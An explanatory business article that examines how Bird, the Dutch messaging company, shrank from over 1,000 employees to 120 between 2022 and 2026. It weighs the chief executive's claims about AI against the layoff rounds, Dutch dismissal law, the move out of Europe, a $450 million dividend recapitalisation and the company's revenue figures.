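# How Bird went from over 1,000 employees to 120, and what its chief executive says AI had to do with it

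## What Bird's chief executive said, and what Bird is

Bird is a Dutch company that sends texts, emails and WhatsApp messages and makes phone calls for other businesses. Robert Vis, its chief executive, founded it in 2011 as MessageBird. In October 2026, newspapers in Israel and India reported that Bird had gone from over 1,000 employees to 120 in about three years, and that Vis attributed some of the drop to AI.

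According to the Indian report, Hindustan Times' *Tech CEO cuts workforce from over 1,000 to 120 in 3 years* (2026), Vis said AI has reduced the need for specialists, who work within one function or skill such as sales, design or data analysis. He also said it has made versatile employees, who can do work from several functions, more valuable. A photo caption adds that even high performers lost their jobs because they lacked "multidisciplinary skills", another term for versatility. The headline, summary and caption all paraphrase Vis, so they don't show how strongly he put it.

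Both statements describe the kind of employee a company wants, but neither by itself explains how Bird went from 1,000 people to 120. A company could replace every specialist with a versatile employee, one for one, and stay the same size. For the headcount to fall, one versatile employee with AI tools has to cover the work of several specialists, or the company has to drop some of the work. For example, when a customer complained that its messages to Brazil were arriving late, an account manager at Bird might once have asked an analyst to pull the delivery data and a writer to draft the explanation. If the account manager can now get a usable data query and a decent first draft from an AI tool, the analyst and the writer have less to do. Vis seems to assume something like this. The caption about high performers fits this too, since even a very good analyst covers only the analysis.

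### Where the story came from

Bird (2026) had already published the staff figures before October, in its 23 September 2026 announcement of a $450 million loan and a new product for AI agents. Tech.eu's *Bird raises $450M in debt, headcount cut from 1,000 peak to 120* (2026) reported them the same day. Two days later Move the Needle's *Bird.com opens its communications network to AI agents* (2026) quoted Vis from the announcement: "We didn't automate to cut headcount." He argued that the aim was higher productivity. The same article cautions that the figures and the explanation are Bird's own, and that the announcement does not establish how much of the change is due to AI. Bird was also launching a product that helps businesses put AI agents to work, so it had an interest in presenting itself as proof that automation is worthwhile.

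It is less clear where Vis made the remarks about specialists. He spoke to the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf* around the time of the announcement, but the passage quoted from that interview in *Bird raises $450M and opens infrastructure to AI agents* (van der Ceelen, 2026) is about American corporations swallowing European technology companies. Neither van der Ceelen nor Move the Needle mentions specialists or versatile staff. The September articles may have left the remarks out, or Vis may have made them later, in an interview or a post before Hindustan Times ran its story on 19 October.

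His September remark and his October remarks are just about compatible. The first describes Bird's aim and the others describe the result, since a company can automate to get more done per person and then find that it needs fewer people. But the September remark makes it harder to see the whole drop in headcount as a plan to replace staff with AI.

The Israeli business daily Globes published *המנכ”ל שפיטר 90% מהעובדים שלו. ומה הוא בכל זאת מגייס?* (2026) on 13 October. The headline means roughly "The CEO who fired 90% of his employees. And what is he recruiting nonetheless?" The article's summary is more careful than most coverage. It reports that Vis attributes *part* of the change to automation and AI, which could mean most of the fall or a tenth of it. A reader would take a stronger claim from the Hindustan Times headline, which puts the job cuts and the praise of AI in one line and leaves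 the reader to connect them.

"Automation and AI" is also broader than "AI". Automation includes ordinary software that follows rules written by a programmer, such as a script that sends every customer an invoice on the first of the month. Companies were using such software to cut clerical work decades before chatbots. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, code, images or speech on request. An AI agent also uses software tools to work towards a goal a person gives it, choosing each step based on what it has found so far. If a rule-based script took over someone's task at Bird, that would count as part of Vis's "automation and AI", even though it has nothing to do with the recent advances that make his remarks newsworthy.

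Globes asks in its headline whom he still hires. The Hindustan Times implies that he hires people who combine skills from several functions, but it does not report which jobs Bird is filling, or how many.

### Fired, or gone

The "90%" in the Globes headline is rounded. A fall from 1,000 to 120 is 88%, and a 90% fall would require a peak of 1,200. The rounding hardly matters, since Bird gives the peak only as "more than 1,000", but the headline's use of the word "fired" matters more.

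Bird has announced or confirmed several rounds of dismissals. In 2022 Vis told staff in *CEO Robert Vis' email to Bird employees* that the company was reducing its team by around 31%. In May 2026 it cut about 20% more, and according to Brussels Signal's *Dutch unicorn Bird slashes European workforce as CEO decries burden* (2026), Vis said the main reason was to be close to Bird's mostly American customers.

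Headcount also shrinks through attrition, when people leave and the company does not replace them. A hypothetical company of 1,000 people that loses 15% of its staff each year and hires nobody would have about 614 employees after three years, without dismissing anyone. In its summary, unlike in its headline, Globes says only that Vis reduced the headcount, which could mean dismissals, attrition or both.

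This distinction matters for what Vis said in October. An announced cut comes with a date, a size and usually a reason. Attrition comes with none of these, so an outsider cannot tell whether a job stayed empty because an AI tool had taken over the work, because the company had dropped the product, or because it was short of money. Vis's single explanation for the entire fall covers some departures that he explained differently at the time and others that nobody ever explained.

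### How a message gets through Bird

Bird runs a messaging platform that businesses use to reach their customers from their own software. Before MessageBird, Vis ran ZayPay, which let people pay for purchases through their mobile phone bills and needed text messages to verify phone numbers. According to Move the Needle, the texts from ZayPay's provider came late or not at all, so Vis's team built its own messaging technology and connected it directly to a Dutch mobile operator. ZayPay's provider became their first customer. The company then went six years without outside investment.

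Bird sells a service that businesses use to send messages to their customers. For example, a shop that sells bicycle parts might want to text its customers when a parcel leaves the warehouse. A developer at the shop opens an account with Bird and receives a key, a string of characters that identifies the shop's computers to Bird's. Bird's *Newsroom* offers a test key immediately, but the shop has to add a payment method and verify a sender before it can send real messages.

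The developer then writes a rule into the shop's order system that texts the phone number on an order when its status changes to "shipped". To send the text, the shop's software calls Bird's API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program accepts from another. The command contains the phone number, the sender and the words of the notice. Bird's homepage, *Communications infrastructure your AI agents operate*, offers ready-made code for this in the programming languages TypeScript, Python and Go, so the developer doesn't have to write much.

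Bird's software then checks the key, finds a route to the operator that serves the customer's number and hands over the text, which the operator's network carries to the phone. If the shop prefers WhatsApp or email, the message goes through WhatsApp's servers or a mail provider instead, but the shop still deals only with Bird. The shop is mostly paying for this single arrangement. Without a messaging platform, it would need a separate arrangement for every channel and, for texts, access to the telephone networks of each country where it has customers. Bird says on an older company page that it rebuilt this telecom technology itself while others licensed theirs, and that it was the first in Asia to connect the chat services Kakao, Line and WeChat to a single API.

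No employee of Bird handles the notice, and this was already true long before generative AI. Bird's *A simpler business. A bigger world* puts the company's traffic at "trillions" of messages a year in more than 150 countries. Even two trillion would be over 16 billion for each of Bird's 120 current employees. The people at a messaging company build and repair the software, deal with operators, sell, and help customers when something breaks. The number of messages is therefore a poor guide to how many employees Bird needs, and it is less surprising for a messaging company to keep its traffic while losing most of its staff than it would be for a parcel delivery company.

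### AI agents as customers

The product that Bird launched in September lets an AI agent decide when to send a message, a decision that a developer made in advance in the bicycle shop example. Move the Needle describes a case that a fixed rule handles badly, in which a replacement part is late and the customer asks where it is. The agent looks up the order, finds the delay, emails an apology and promises an update the next day. It then has to check the order again the next day, and if the customer now wants a refund, it may have to pass the case to a person.

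To do that, the agent needs an email account, permission to use it and a way to read the replies. Bird's Agentic Harness gives AI agents access to the company's email, messaging and voice services. Agents can connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for finding and using outside tools, or by typing commands in a terminal. They can also get their own mobile phone plan. Bird had added mailboxes for agents in July, and a business can restrict such a mailbox to approved senders. The business remains responsible for getting any legally required consent from the people its agent contacts.

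Bird announced the Agentic Harness and its headcount together, but the launch isn't evidence for what Vis said about his staff. The product lets other companies' agents send messages. Whether AI made Bird's own analysts or salespeople unnecessary depends on what tools Bird uses internally and whose work they took over, and the launch provides no information about either.

### Who the customers are

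Bird's customers are businesses, and according to Brussels Signal, the customer base leans heavily towards the United States. Some have their own developers and buy only the infrastructure for sending texts, login codes or calls reliably. Others want finished software. TechCrunch's *Bird cuts 120 jobs as part of ‘strategic realignment’* describes a customer relationship management platform, which companies use to keep track of their customers and to handle marketing, sales and payments by email, text and WhatsApp. The article names Twilio, Klaviyo and Attentive as rivals. Twilio is best known for communications infrastructure, while Klaviyo and Attentive sell marketing software.

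Bird's size relative to them is hard to judge. Bird claims on its homepage that its network carries 40% of the world's commercial messages. That would be an extraordinary share for a company with rivals this large, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as a commercial message.

### The other Bird

A different company called Bird, from Los Angeles, rents out electric scooters. Electrek's *Electric scooter and micromobility giant Bird lays off 23% of employees* (2022) reported that it made those layoffs in June 2022. The messaging company made its 31% cut the same year. In December 2023, the scooter company was trying to reorganise under Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in Florida, Fortune (2023) reported.

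Browning (2026), in *Bird set for global shutdown on 15 December*, draws on recordings of a meeting on 25 November at which the other Bird's chief executive, Stewart Lyons, told European staff that operations would cease worldwide on 15 December. A consultant on the call said that the company lacked the money to pay the severance it owed. Anyone who searches for "Bird layoffs" will find stories about both companies, and because Vis's Bird lost nearly all its staff just before the other shut down, readers could mistake them for the same company.

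The number 120 is a smaller source of confusion because it appears twice in the messaging company's history. In the reports of autumn 2026 it is the number of employees who remain, but in the TechCrunch headline it is the number who lost their jobs in an earlier round of layoffs, about a third of the workforce at the time.

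## The job cuts of 2022 to 2025 and the reasons given

### How MessageBird grew

MessageBird took eight years to reach about 250 employees, then grew to several times that number through acquisitions and hiring. Vis founded it with Adriaan Mol, according to Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam’s MessageBird lays off 31% workforce amid ‘uncertain economy’*, and took no money from investors until 2017, when the venture capital firms Accel and Atomico invested $60 million. Song and Maini (2023), in *MessageBird*, quote Vis explaining in 2018 how he had avoided the "too fast, too furious" approach to growth. He said the company hired and spent according to what the business needed, "staying as lean as possible for as long as possible".

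In July 2019 the company had nearly 250 employees, according to an Irish Department of Enterprise announcement about its new Dublin office. In October 2020 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3 billion and began buying other companies. The first was Pusher, a London firm whose software sends live notifications such as breaking news alerts (Pratty, 2020, *MessageBird acquires Pusher in $35m deal*). Pusher brought only 25 people, according to Techzine's *MessageBird acquires Pusher for $35 million*. Early in 2021 Vis told Forbes about two more purchases, the Amsterdam video meeting startup 24sessions and the Atlanta startup Hull, which tracks a company's customer data across messaging channels. He would not confirm their prices to Silicon Canals.

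MessageBird then bought SparkPost, an American email delivery company, for $600 million in April 2021. To pay for it, MessageBird extended its latest funding round to $1 billion. According to Song and Maini, 30% of that extension was debt and the rest was shares. SparkPost had 250 employees, and Technical.ly (2021) reported that they would bring MessageBird's total to 700. In Bloomberg Law's *MessageBird Raises $800 Million, Buys U.S. Startup SparkPost* (2021), Vis said that MessageBird had "maybe 20 folks in the U.S." before the deal and would have about 300 afterwards.

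Without SparkPost's 250 employees, the combined company's 700 drops to about 450, so MessageBird had already added some 200 people in less than two years. It hired most of them, unless 24sessions and Hull were much larger than Pusher. Song and Maini say the purchases of Hull and SparkPost added over 800 employees, which cannot be right if the combined company had 700. Bird now says it had more than 1,000 employees at its peak. It would have needed another 300 people after April 2021 to reach that number, and it did plan to grow, including by nearly doubling its staff in Asia that year.

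### November 2022

MessageBird announced a first round of dismissals on 31 October 2022. Four weeks later Vis emailed the staff about a second. Together, the two rounds would cut around 31% of the October workforce by the end of the year.

The chief executive cited rising inflation and interest rates, a change in how investors valued businesses, and his conviction that most of the world economy would fall into recession in 2023. But he also wrote "I alone made the mistakes leading up to this", and said the company had increased its headcount too fast and been too slow to integrate the businesses it bought. Slow integration leads to job cuts later because the buyer keeps paying for duplicate teams and systems, such as two finance teams and two billing systems, until it merges them.

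Vis wrote that the company had returned to profit in late 2021 and was still profitable, with sales of more than $600 million a year. He said the dismissals were meant to prepare for a bad 2023. Many other technology companies were also cutting jobs. DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam tech firm Messagebird cuts workforce by 31%, or 240 jobs* (2022) mentions cuts in the same month at the Eindhoven software firm Sendcloud and the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.

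A chief executive who is dismissing people has an obvious motive to blame the world economy, so that half of the explanation deserves some suspicion. His admission about hiring is easier to believe because it was embarrassing, particularly after he had praised his own restraint in 2018, and because the company had grown from 250 to 700 people in under two years.

Vis did not mention AI in the email, which is unsurprising given its date. Tech.eu's *MessageBird goes for a smaller nest* (2022) covered the email on 29 November, the layoff tracker LayoffCheck's *MessageBird Layoffs* gives the same date, and DutchNews.nl has Vis writing on a Tuesday, which 29 November was. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next day. Software developers could already buy AI coding assistants, so the date does not rule out that some people at MessageBird worked with generative AI. But if AI had made a noticeable part of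 the staff unnecessary, Vis could have said so in his long email explaining the layoffs.

The copy of the email on Bird's website differs slightly from the original. Tech.eu quoted Vis as writing "We bootstrapped MessageBird", and the website now has "We bootstrapped Bird", so somebody edited the text after the company changed its name in 2024. They probably did not remove a passage about AI, because Tech.eu, DutchNews.nl and the Dutch IT publication Computable all summarised the reasons at the time, and none of them reported such a passage.

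Vis gave only the percentage, so the number of people who lost their jobs is less certain. DutchNews.nl put it at 240 and Computable at about 250. If 240 people were 31% of the staff, MessageBird had about 775 employees in October 2022; if 250 were, it had about 805. A 31% cut to a staff of 1,000 would have been 310 jobs. The newspapers may have used an old headcount, or the company may have already shrunk from its peak before the first announcement. Even at 240, this was the largest round of dismissals at Bird for which anyone has published a number.

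### What the staff received, and what Dutch law requires

Everyone who had to leave would hear within 15 minutes of the email, and a manager would talk to each of them over the following day. They would get three months' compensation, or more if they had been there a long time, plus pay for unused holiday and, if eligible, a share of their bonus. Vis put them on garden leave, meaning they stopped working but were paid until their contracts ended. He also promised individual arrangements for employees on work visas and noted that the structure of the severance pay depended on local law.

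That legislation is fairly strict in the Netherlands. Under the Dutch Civil Code, an employer that wants to end a permanent contract for economic reasons needs prior permission from the UWV, the public employee insurance agency, unless the employee agrees to leave. The employer has to show that the job is disappearing for business reasons and that it cannot move the employee to another suitable job within a reasonable time, with training if necessary. If it intends to dismiss 20 or more people in one region within three months, it must also notify the UWV and the trade unions, and ask its works council for advice if it has one.

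The employer has little say in who is dismissed, and performance hardly matters. The employer first groups employees whose jobs are interchangeable, for example all the account managers. It then divides each group into age bands and spreads the dismissals over the bands in proportion to their size. Within each band, the people who joined last leave first.

According to a remark reported in October 2026, even high performers at Bird lost their jobs because they lacked multidisciplinary skills. But an employer that goes through the UWV cannot simply dismiss a strong account manager and keep a weaker but more versatile one who does the same job. It can abolish a whole category of job or offer the account manager enough money to sign a settlement. Many of Bird's employees worked outside the Netherlands, where other rules apply.

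The three months' pay offered in 2022 would be consistent with settlements. The statutory payment on dismissal in the Netherlands is a third of a month's salary for each year of service, so an employee needs nine years to earn that much. MessageBird was eleven years old and had hired most of its people recently. If the three months came on top of pay during the notice period, the offer was better than the legal minimum for nearly all the Dutch staff. An employer has good reason to offer more than the minimum when it needs employees to sign an agreement. Vis did not say in the email whether the company relied on settlements or applied to the UWV.

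### Early 2024

MessageBird became Bird on 1 February 2024. In the announcement, Bird (2024) accused competitors of charging artificially high markups and said, "We don’t believe in profiting off consumers." Vis wrote in a blog post that the company was "taking our margins to zero", Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch software firm MessageBird rebrands as Bird, slashes prices*. Brussels Signal reported that Bird cut text message prices by 90%.

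The 90% price cut and the zero margin are hard to reconcile. A messaging company pays telephone operators a fee for each text, and its gross margin is the share of sales left after such direct costs. Song and Maini estimated the gross margin at 45 to 50% for Twilio and 15 to 20% for Sinch, a Swedish competitor. A company with a 50% margin reaches zero once it halves its prices. Bird would have needed a 90% gross margin on texts to reach zero only after a 90% cut, which is very unlikely. The 90% probably applied to Bird's own markup or to texts to certain countries. But if Vis meant the zero literally, Bird stopped making money on what had been its main product and would have to earn it from other software sold to the same customers.

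About a month after the price cut, Bird dismissed 90 people. LayoffCheck lists the cut as 20% of the staff, on 5 March 2024, which implies about 450 employees beforehand. That is plausible, since Song and Maini's profile listed 487 employees in August 2023.

Techzine's *AI is often just a good excuse for layoffs* is the fullest account of the dismissals, and the most hostile. The 90 were well-paid salespeople, and Bird took less than seven minutes to tell them they were being dismissed. Any of them on permanent Dutch contracts must have stayed on the payroll for a while, because such contracts can't be ended that quickly. According to Techzine, Vis had concluded that the company no longer needed them, and that with AI the remaining 80% of the staff could work as efficiently as before.

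Techzine paraphrases Vis here rather than quoting him, and it names no AI tool that Bird had introduced and no task that such a tool had taken over. As reported, Vis's claim is therefore about the output of the whole company after the cut. He does not say that software now did the work of the 90 salespeople, although a reader could easily take it that way.

Techzine did not believe either version. On the suggestion that AI was already good enough to eliminate jobs, it wrote, "There is no evidence for that." It argued that language models had been in common use for only about a year, and that the large technology companies had offered mature generative AI platforms for only a few months, so Bird could hardly have learned which employees it could do without. It also argued that the tools cost money at first, because a company needs people with AI expertise to put them to use.

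The Techzine article also offers an alternative explanation for such layoffs. It quotes Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute, who in an interview with Business Insider called the fight against robots "a nice cover story" for ordinary cost-cutting. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had suggested that technology companies simply hired too many people. The article includes no reply from Bird.

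This argument is mostly about companies in general, and Techzine did not examine Bird's sales department. In early 2024, a language model could write a decent first email to a potential customer, summarise a call and answer routine questions about a product. That would have saved significant time for a salesperson who spent half the week on such tasks, and a company could in principle have seen the saving within a year. But it would be surprising if the time saved had matched the work of exactly the people Bird dismissed, and had done so all at once, a month after Bird changed how it made money.

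The new prices better explain why the cut fell on sales. A company that earns nothing on texts cannot afford to pay people well to sell them, and very low prices are supposed to attract customers without much persuasion. But Bird also launched a range of new products along with its new name, and somebody had to sell those. It may have wanted different salespeople for them, or fewer. AI could have made that easier, but the price cut alone would have been reason enough to shrink the old sales team.

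Bird was not losing money when it made the cut. A source told Sterling that the company had earned about €80 million in 2023 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

### What Vis told shareholders in January 2025

In January 2025 Vis published his first letter to shareholders. Silicon Canals quotes his accompanying LinkedIn post, in which he looked back on three years of "excruciating pain" and listed "decreasing headcount by 70%" among the results. When he reported that reduction, a month before the next round of dismissals, he had publicly given AI as the reason for only one round, the 90 jobs cut in early 2024.

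The letter also describes automation that doesn't depend on generative AI. Bird had moved its operations from more than 35 separate systems to software it had built itself. The old systems included Salesforce for sales, Zendesk for customer support and Jira for managing projects. Bird had also cut its banking relationships from 35 to three. Operating expenses fell by 17% in a year.

Such a change can easily eliminate jobs. When sales, finance and support each use a separate system, somebody has to copy customer details between them or maintain the software that does it, and somebody has to find the mistake when the records don't match. If all three teams use one database, most of that work disappears. Vis told an interviewer from the telecoms conference TADSummit (2025) that Bird had begun building this software about three and a half years earlier, and that AI later sped up the transition.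 That puts the start in mid-2021, well before ChatGPT was released.

In the same interview he estimated that AI agents handled 30% of the tasks in a workflow such as accounts payable, where a company checks and pays its suppliers' bills, and people handled the other 70%. He expected the proportions to reverse quickly and agents to do all of the tasks eventually.

TADSummit's summary does not make clear whether Vis meant Bird's own accounts department or companies that used its software. A share of tasks also isn't a share of working hours, since an agent may take the quick ones. Still, people were doing most of the work in Vis's example. If agents handled 30% of tasks in January 2025 even at a company as keen on automation as Bird, they can't have been the main reason its headcount had fallen by 70%.

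### February 2025

Bird cut another 120 jobs, about a third of its staff, in a round that LayoffCheck dates to 10 February 2025. (These are not the 120 employees who remained in 2026.) That implies Bird had about 360 employees before the cut and 240 after it. It also had about 360 after the 2024 dismissals, so its size had barely changed in between.

Vis told TechCrunch that new AI tools had contributed to the cut, but that Bird also wanted to "position our teams closer to our customers" in the Americas and Asia, according to TNW's *Dutch unicorn Bird flees ‘overregulated’ Europe for ‘global hubs’* (2025). Most of the jobs were in Europe. According to LayoffCheck, he called the cut a "strategic realignment" and did not present it as a way to save money.

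Bird must still have saved a good deal. Vis told the Amsterdam newspaper *Het Parool* that the company paid its staff between €90,000 and €120,000 a year, according to DutchNews.nl's *Bird is leaving the Netherlands, blaming “bad climate for tech”* (2025). At those salaries, 120 jobs cost €11 million to €14 million a year before social contributions.

Moving closer to American and Asian customers explains why people in Europe lost their jobs, but not why Bird became smaller and stayed smaller, since it could have opened the same jobs in a place like New York. Either Bird no longer needed some of those jobs, possibly because of AI tools or the new in-house software, or it stopped doing the work. Vis's claim that AI contributed is more plausible here than in 2024, because the tools had improved and Bird had had another year to learn to use them. He did not say how many of the 120 job cuts he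 attributed to AI.

### "Mostly leaving Europe"

Two weeks later, Vis announced on LinkedIn that Bird would move most of its operations out of Europe. It would open three offices in the United States, one each in Singapore, Dubai and Istanbul, and a "meditation, rejuvenation, and health centre" for employees in Thailand. Bird would keep an office in Lithuania and, for the time being, continue to pay its taxes in the Netherlands.

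Vis told Sterling by text message, "We are mostly leaving Europe". He said that Europe lacked the environment Bird needed "to innovate in an AI-first era of technology" and that he expected European regulation to block innovation. He told TNW that the EU's AI Act, financing, compensation, taxes and employment law made it hard to run a company there. heise online's *Bird leaves EU* said that his criticism to Reuters was not much more specific than that.

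Vis was more specific with *Het Parool*, where he talked mostly about staff. Competitors such as Salesforce and Twilio could give employees stock options on favourable tax terms. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed today, so someone who joins a growing company early can make a lot of money. Vis said that offering options on such terms was barely possible in the Netherlands, so talented people did not come.

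He also thought redundancy rules were unsuited to technology companies. In the United States, he said, people in the industry work 10 or 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and can lose their jobs overnight but quickly find new ones. Bird paid high salaries partly to compensate its employees for a similar risk.

Vis complained about a shortage of skilled people two weeks after dismissing a third of the staff. He could have had too many employees in some jobs and too few good engineers in others, so the complaint doesn't necessarily contradict the dismissals. His complaint about stock options is reasonable for a company that competes with Silicon Valley for engineers.

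The complaint about dismissal rules explains the job cuts less well. Strict rules make dismissals slower and more expensive, so if anything they should have kept Bird's headcount up. They also didn't stop Vis from making three large cuts in a little over two years. They are a reason to hire elsewhere next time, which is what he said he would do.

AI regulation explains even less. The AI Act applies to AI systems that companies sell in the EU, wherever their offices are, so Bird could not avoid it by moving people to New York as long as it kept selling such products to European customers. Vis did not name a product that the Act had stopped Bird from building. He may have worried more about where regulation was heading than about any rule already in force.

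Reports differ on how much of Bird remained in Amsterdam. According to DutchNews.nl, the office had 600 employees at its height and would keep about 40 once the move was complete. IO+'s *Tech giant Bird leaves the Netherlands* (2025) says that Bird was closing the office altogether, and that Amsterdam had about 600 employees "until recently" and now had 240. Both articles draw on the interview in *Het Parool*. The DutchNews.nl version is more credible, because Bird had only about 360 employees worldwide before the February cut. The 240 in the IO+ article may be the number who remained worldwide after that cut, or the number who lost their jobs in 2022.

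## 2026: cuts in Europe, a $450 million loan and a staff of 120

In November 2025, nine months after Vis said that Bird was mostly leaving Europe, the company tried to buy CM.com, a Dutch competitor. Bird (2025) offered €165.8 million, or €5.16 a share, which was 20% above the previous day's closing price. Vis said the deal would create "a European champion in AI-powered customer engagement". Bird (2025) withdrew the proposal 25 days later, on 30 November.

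Bird is this small partly because its bid for CM.com failed. If the bid had succeeded, Bird would have taken on CM.com's employees, and its headcount would have gone up however much of its own work AI could do. Wilkinson (2026), in *Bird’s Earnings Signal a New CX Reality*, sees the bid as part of a strategy of buying competitors and moving their customers onto Bird's platform to earn more from them. This strategy would probably have led to job cuts at CM.com too, but it would have been unlikely to bring the combined staff down to 120 within a year.

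### The May 2026 cut

Bird cut about 20% of its worldwide staff in May 2026, mostly in Europe. Vis explained the cut in a note to employees, which Brussels Signal summarised. His main reason was to be closer to customers, since companies headquartered in the United States brought in 75% of Bird's revenue, while Bird had built its engineering and operations around Amsterdam. He added that "building a global tech company from a European base has also gotten harder", and called this "part of the picture here". His third reason, in Brussels Signal's paraphrase, was that AI had automated tasks that once required dedicated staff.

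The article's headline has Vis criticizing the burden on technology companies in the EU and doesn't mention AI, so anyone who read only the headline would think his second reason was his first. By October, the newspapers were focusing on AI instead.

The 75% figure is based on where customers have their headquarters, which is not necessarily where their messages go. If Uber, a Bird customer, texts a rider in São Paulo, that presumably counts as American revenue. A salesperson who wants to meet Uber's managers should be in the United States. Location matters much less for an engineer who maintains the connection to a Brazilian phone operator, although time zones are a nuisance, since it is already six in the evening in Amsterdam when people in San Francisco start work at nine.

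Bird said it would continue to hire engineers and sales and marketing staff in the United States. If it had replaced every lost European job there, its headcount would have stayed the same. The first two reasons therefore explain where Bird wanted its employees, and only the third explains why it might need fewer of them. The difficulty of building a company in Europe also doesn't explain the timing well, because Vis said that difficulty had grown over a decade.

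The May 2026 cut was probably small, between about 30 and 48 jobs. Bird had about 240 employees after the dismissals of February 2025. If it still had 240 in May 2026, a 20% cut removed 48 jobs and left 192, and another 72 people must have left by September. If the May cut alone brought Bird down to 120, it dismissed 30 of about 150 employees, and 90 people had already left since February 2025. Either way, more people seem to have left outside the announced cuts than in the May cut, and Vis explained only the May cut in his note.

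### The September announcement

Bird's latest headcount figure is 120, given in the loan announcement on 23 September 2026. News since October that "Bird" is closing is about the scooter company of the same name. Browning reported on 3 December that the scooter company is transferring some of its North American operations to Bolt, another transport company.

In the announcement, Vis said that Bird wanted higher productivity and "didn’t automate to cut headcount". This fits poorly with his note from May, in which he listed automation among his reasons for dismissing a fifth of the staff. Bird's March shareholder letter supports him to some extent. According to Wilkinson, Bird attributed its profits to replacing outside software and automating workflows "instead of scaling through headcount", which is a way to avoid hiring.

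In the same announcement, Bird launched the Agentic Harness, which agents in programs such as Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor can connect to. Customers can switch to another AI model without building a new connection for every task. Move the Needle describes separate permissions for sending messages and managing mailboxes, so a business could let an agent read and sort customers' emails without letting it answer them. Agents also have to check what happened to their messages, because an email service can accept an email that never reaches the inbox. Bird says it monitors for abuse, but its customers have to make sure their agents stop messaging people who opt out.

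### Who gets the $400 million

J.P. Morgan led the financing, together with Capital One, Citi and other lenders. Bird receives the $400 million term loan as a lump sum and has to repay it with interest by a fixed date. The other $50 million is a revolving credit facility, which lets Bird borrow up to the limit, repay and borrow again. Bird pays interest only on what it has drawn, usually plus a small fee on the rest.

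Reports differ on what the money is for. Van der Ceelen writes that Bird plans to use it to expand, including in the United States, but also, "among other things", to pay existing shareholders. Bird's own headlines may have added to the confusion. In English, Bird announced that it "secures $450m financing as it launches" its infrastructure for AI agents, which means only that the two happened at the same time. The French headline, *Bird.com lève 450 millions de dollars pour le lancement d'une infrastructure* (2026), means that Bird raised the money for the launch.

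In its announcement, Bird called the loan a dividend recapitalisation that gives money to existing shareholders, including current and former employees who own equity. Move the Needle notes that Bird did not say it would spend the $450 million on the new platform, and Tech.eu also gives the payment to shareholders as the purpose. Bird may well use the credit facility, or whatever is left of the term loan, to expand. But its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) was $149 million in 2025, so it had little need for a loan of this size to open a few offices.

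In a dividend recapitalisation, a company borrows money and pays it out to its owners, who keep their shares. If Bird distributed the whole $400 million in proportion to ownership, someone with 1% of the shares would receive $4 million and still own 1% of Bird. But Bird would owe the banks $400 million, so the 1% stake would be worth about $4 million less. The shareholder would have turned part of an investment that is hard to sell into cash.

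This helps explain Vis's remark to *De Telegraaf* that the financing was his way of pushing back against American corporations buying up European technology companies. Accel and Atomico first invested in 2017. Such investors eventually want their money back, and usually get it when a company is sold or goes public. Bird said it was doing neither. By borrowing, it could pay its investors and stay independent, although the three banks it named are all American.

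Some people who lost their jobs at Bird may also receive money if they own shares. Many technology companies instead give employees options to buy shares, which often expire a few months after the employee leaves. A salesperson dismissed in 2024 who let the options expire would probably get nothing.

### Did the job cuts pay for the dividend?

Bird's debt is moderate relative to its earnings. The company gave its 2025 EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) as $165 million, so the term loan is about 2.4 times EBITDA, or 2.7 times if Bird also draws the whole credit facility. Private equity firms often put debt of five or six times EBITDA on the companies they buy. The moderate borrowing is some reason to doubt that Bird dismissed people in May in order to borrow more four months later, although lower payroll raises EBITDA, which lenders often use to decide how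 much to lend.

The dismissals probably had a modest effect on the loan. The middle of the salary range that DutchNews.nl reported, €90,000 to €120,000 a year, is about $124,000, so cutting one job would support roughly $300,000 of extra debt at the same multiple. Cutting the 30 to 48 jobs in May would support $9 million to $14 million. Even the whole fall from about 360 employees in early 2025 to 120 would support only about $70 million of the $400 million. These sums leave out social contributions, bonuses and office space, but including them would not change the conclusion much.

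Bird should be able to repay the loan. If it put an amount equal to its 2025 free cash flow toward repayment each year, it would need about two years and eight months, plus some time for interest. Bird's summary of the deal does not give the interest rate. If the rate were 8%, interest on the term loan would be $32 million a year, about twice what 120 employees would cost at the salaries Vis gave. In January 2025, Bird had told its shareholders that it was free of debt, according to Silicon Canals.

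### Revenue and profit

Bird has given two EBITDA figures for 2025. In the March letter it reported $244 million in net revenue and $157 million in "cash EBITDA", and in September it gave EBITDA as $165 million. Companies have some freedom in how they calculate EBITDA, and for "cash EBITDA" they often also subtract the cost of developing software, which accounting rules let them spread over several years. That could explain the $8 million difference. Bird kept 64% of its net revenue as EBITDA by the March figures, or 66% using the September figure and net revenue rounded to $250 million, as in Brussels Signal.

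Those percentages would be lower if Bird calculated them from everything its customers paid. Suppose a shop pays Bird $100 to send texts, and Bird passes $80 of that on to phone operators. Bird's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue, as messaging companies usually define it, is $20. If Bird spends $8 on staff and other operating costs, its EBITDA is $12, which is 60% of net revenue but 12% of gross revenue.

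For the same reason, it is misleading to compare the $244 million with the figure from 2022, when Vis told employees that sales were running at more than $600 million a year. That figure was a run rate, which scales up sales from a recent month or quarter to a full year. More importantly, it probably included the fees for phone operators. If Bird kept 40% after those fees, its net revenue in 2022 would have been $240 million, almost the same as in 2025. If it kept only 20%, net revenue would have been $120 million, about half the 2025 figure. So Bird may have shrunk, stayed the same size or grown, depending on a margin that Vis did not give in the email.

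The comparison with 2024 is more informative. Silicon Canals reported revenue of €207.4 million for that year and a gross margin of 83% in the last quarter. That margin would be far too high if Bird still counted operator fees as revenue, so the €207.4 million was probably net revenue too. The table converts the 2024 figures at that year's average exchange rate, about $1.08 to the euro, and uses the March figures for 2025. The last row is the difference between the first two.

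| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | about $224 million | $244 million |
| EBITDA | about $90 million | $157 million |
| Costs before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation | about $134 million | $87 million |

Net revenue grew by about 9%, and EBITDA by about 74%. Vis claimed that EBITDA grew by 100%, which would put the 2024 figure at $78 million instead of $90 million. He may have compared "cash EBITDA" in both years, in which case the table somewhat understates profit growth.

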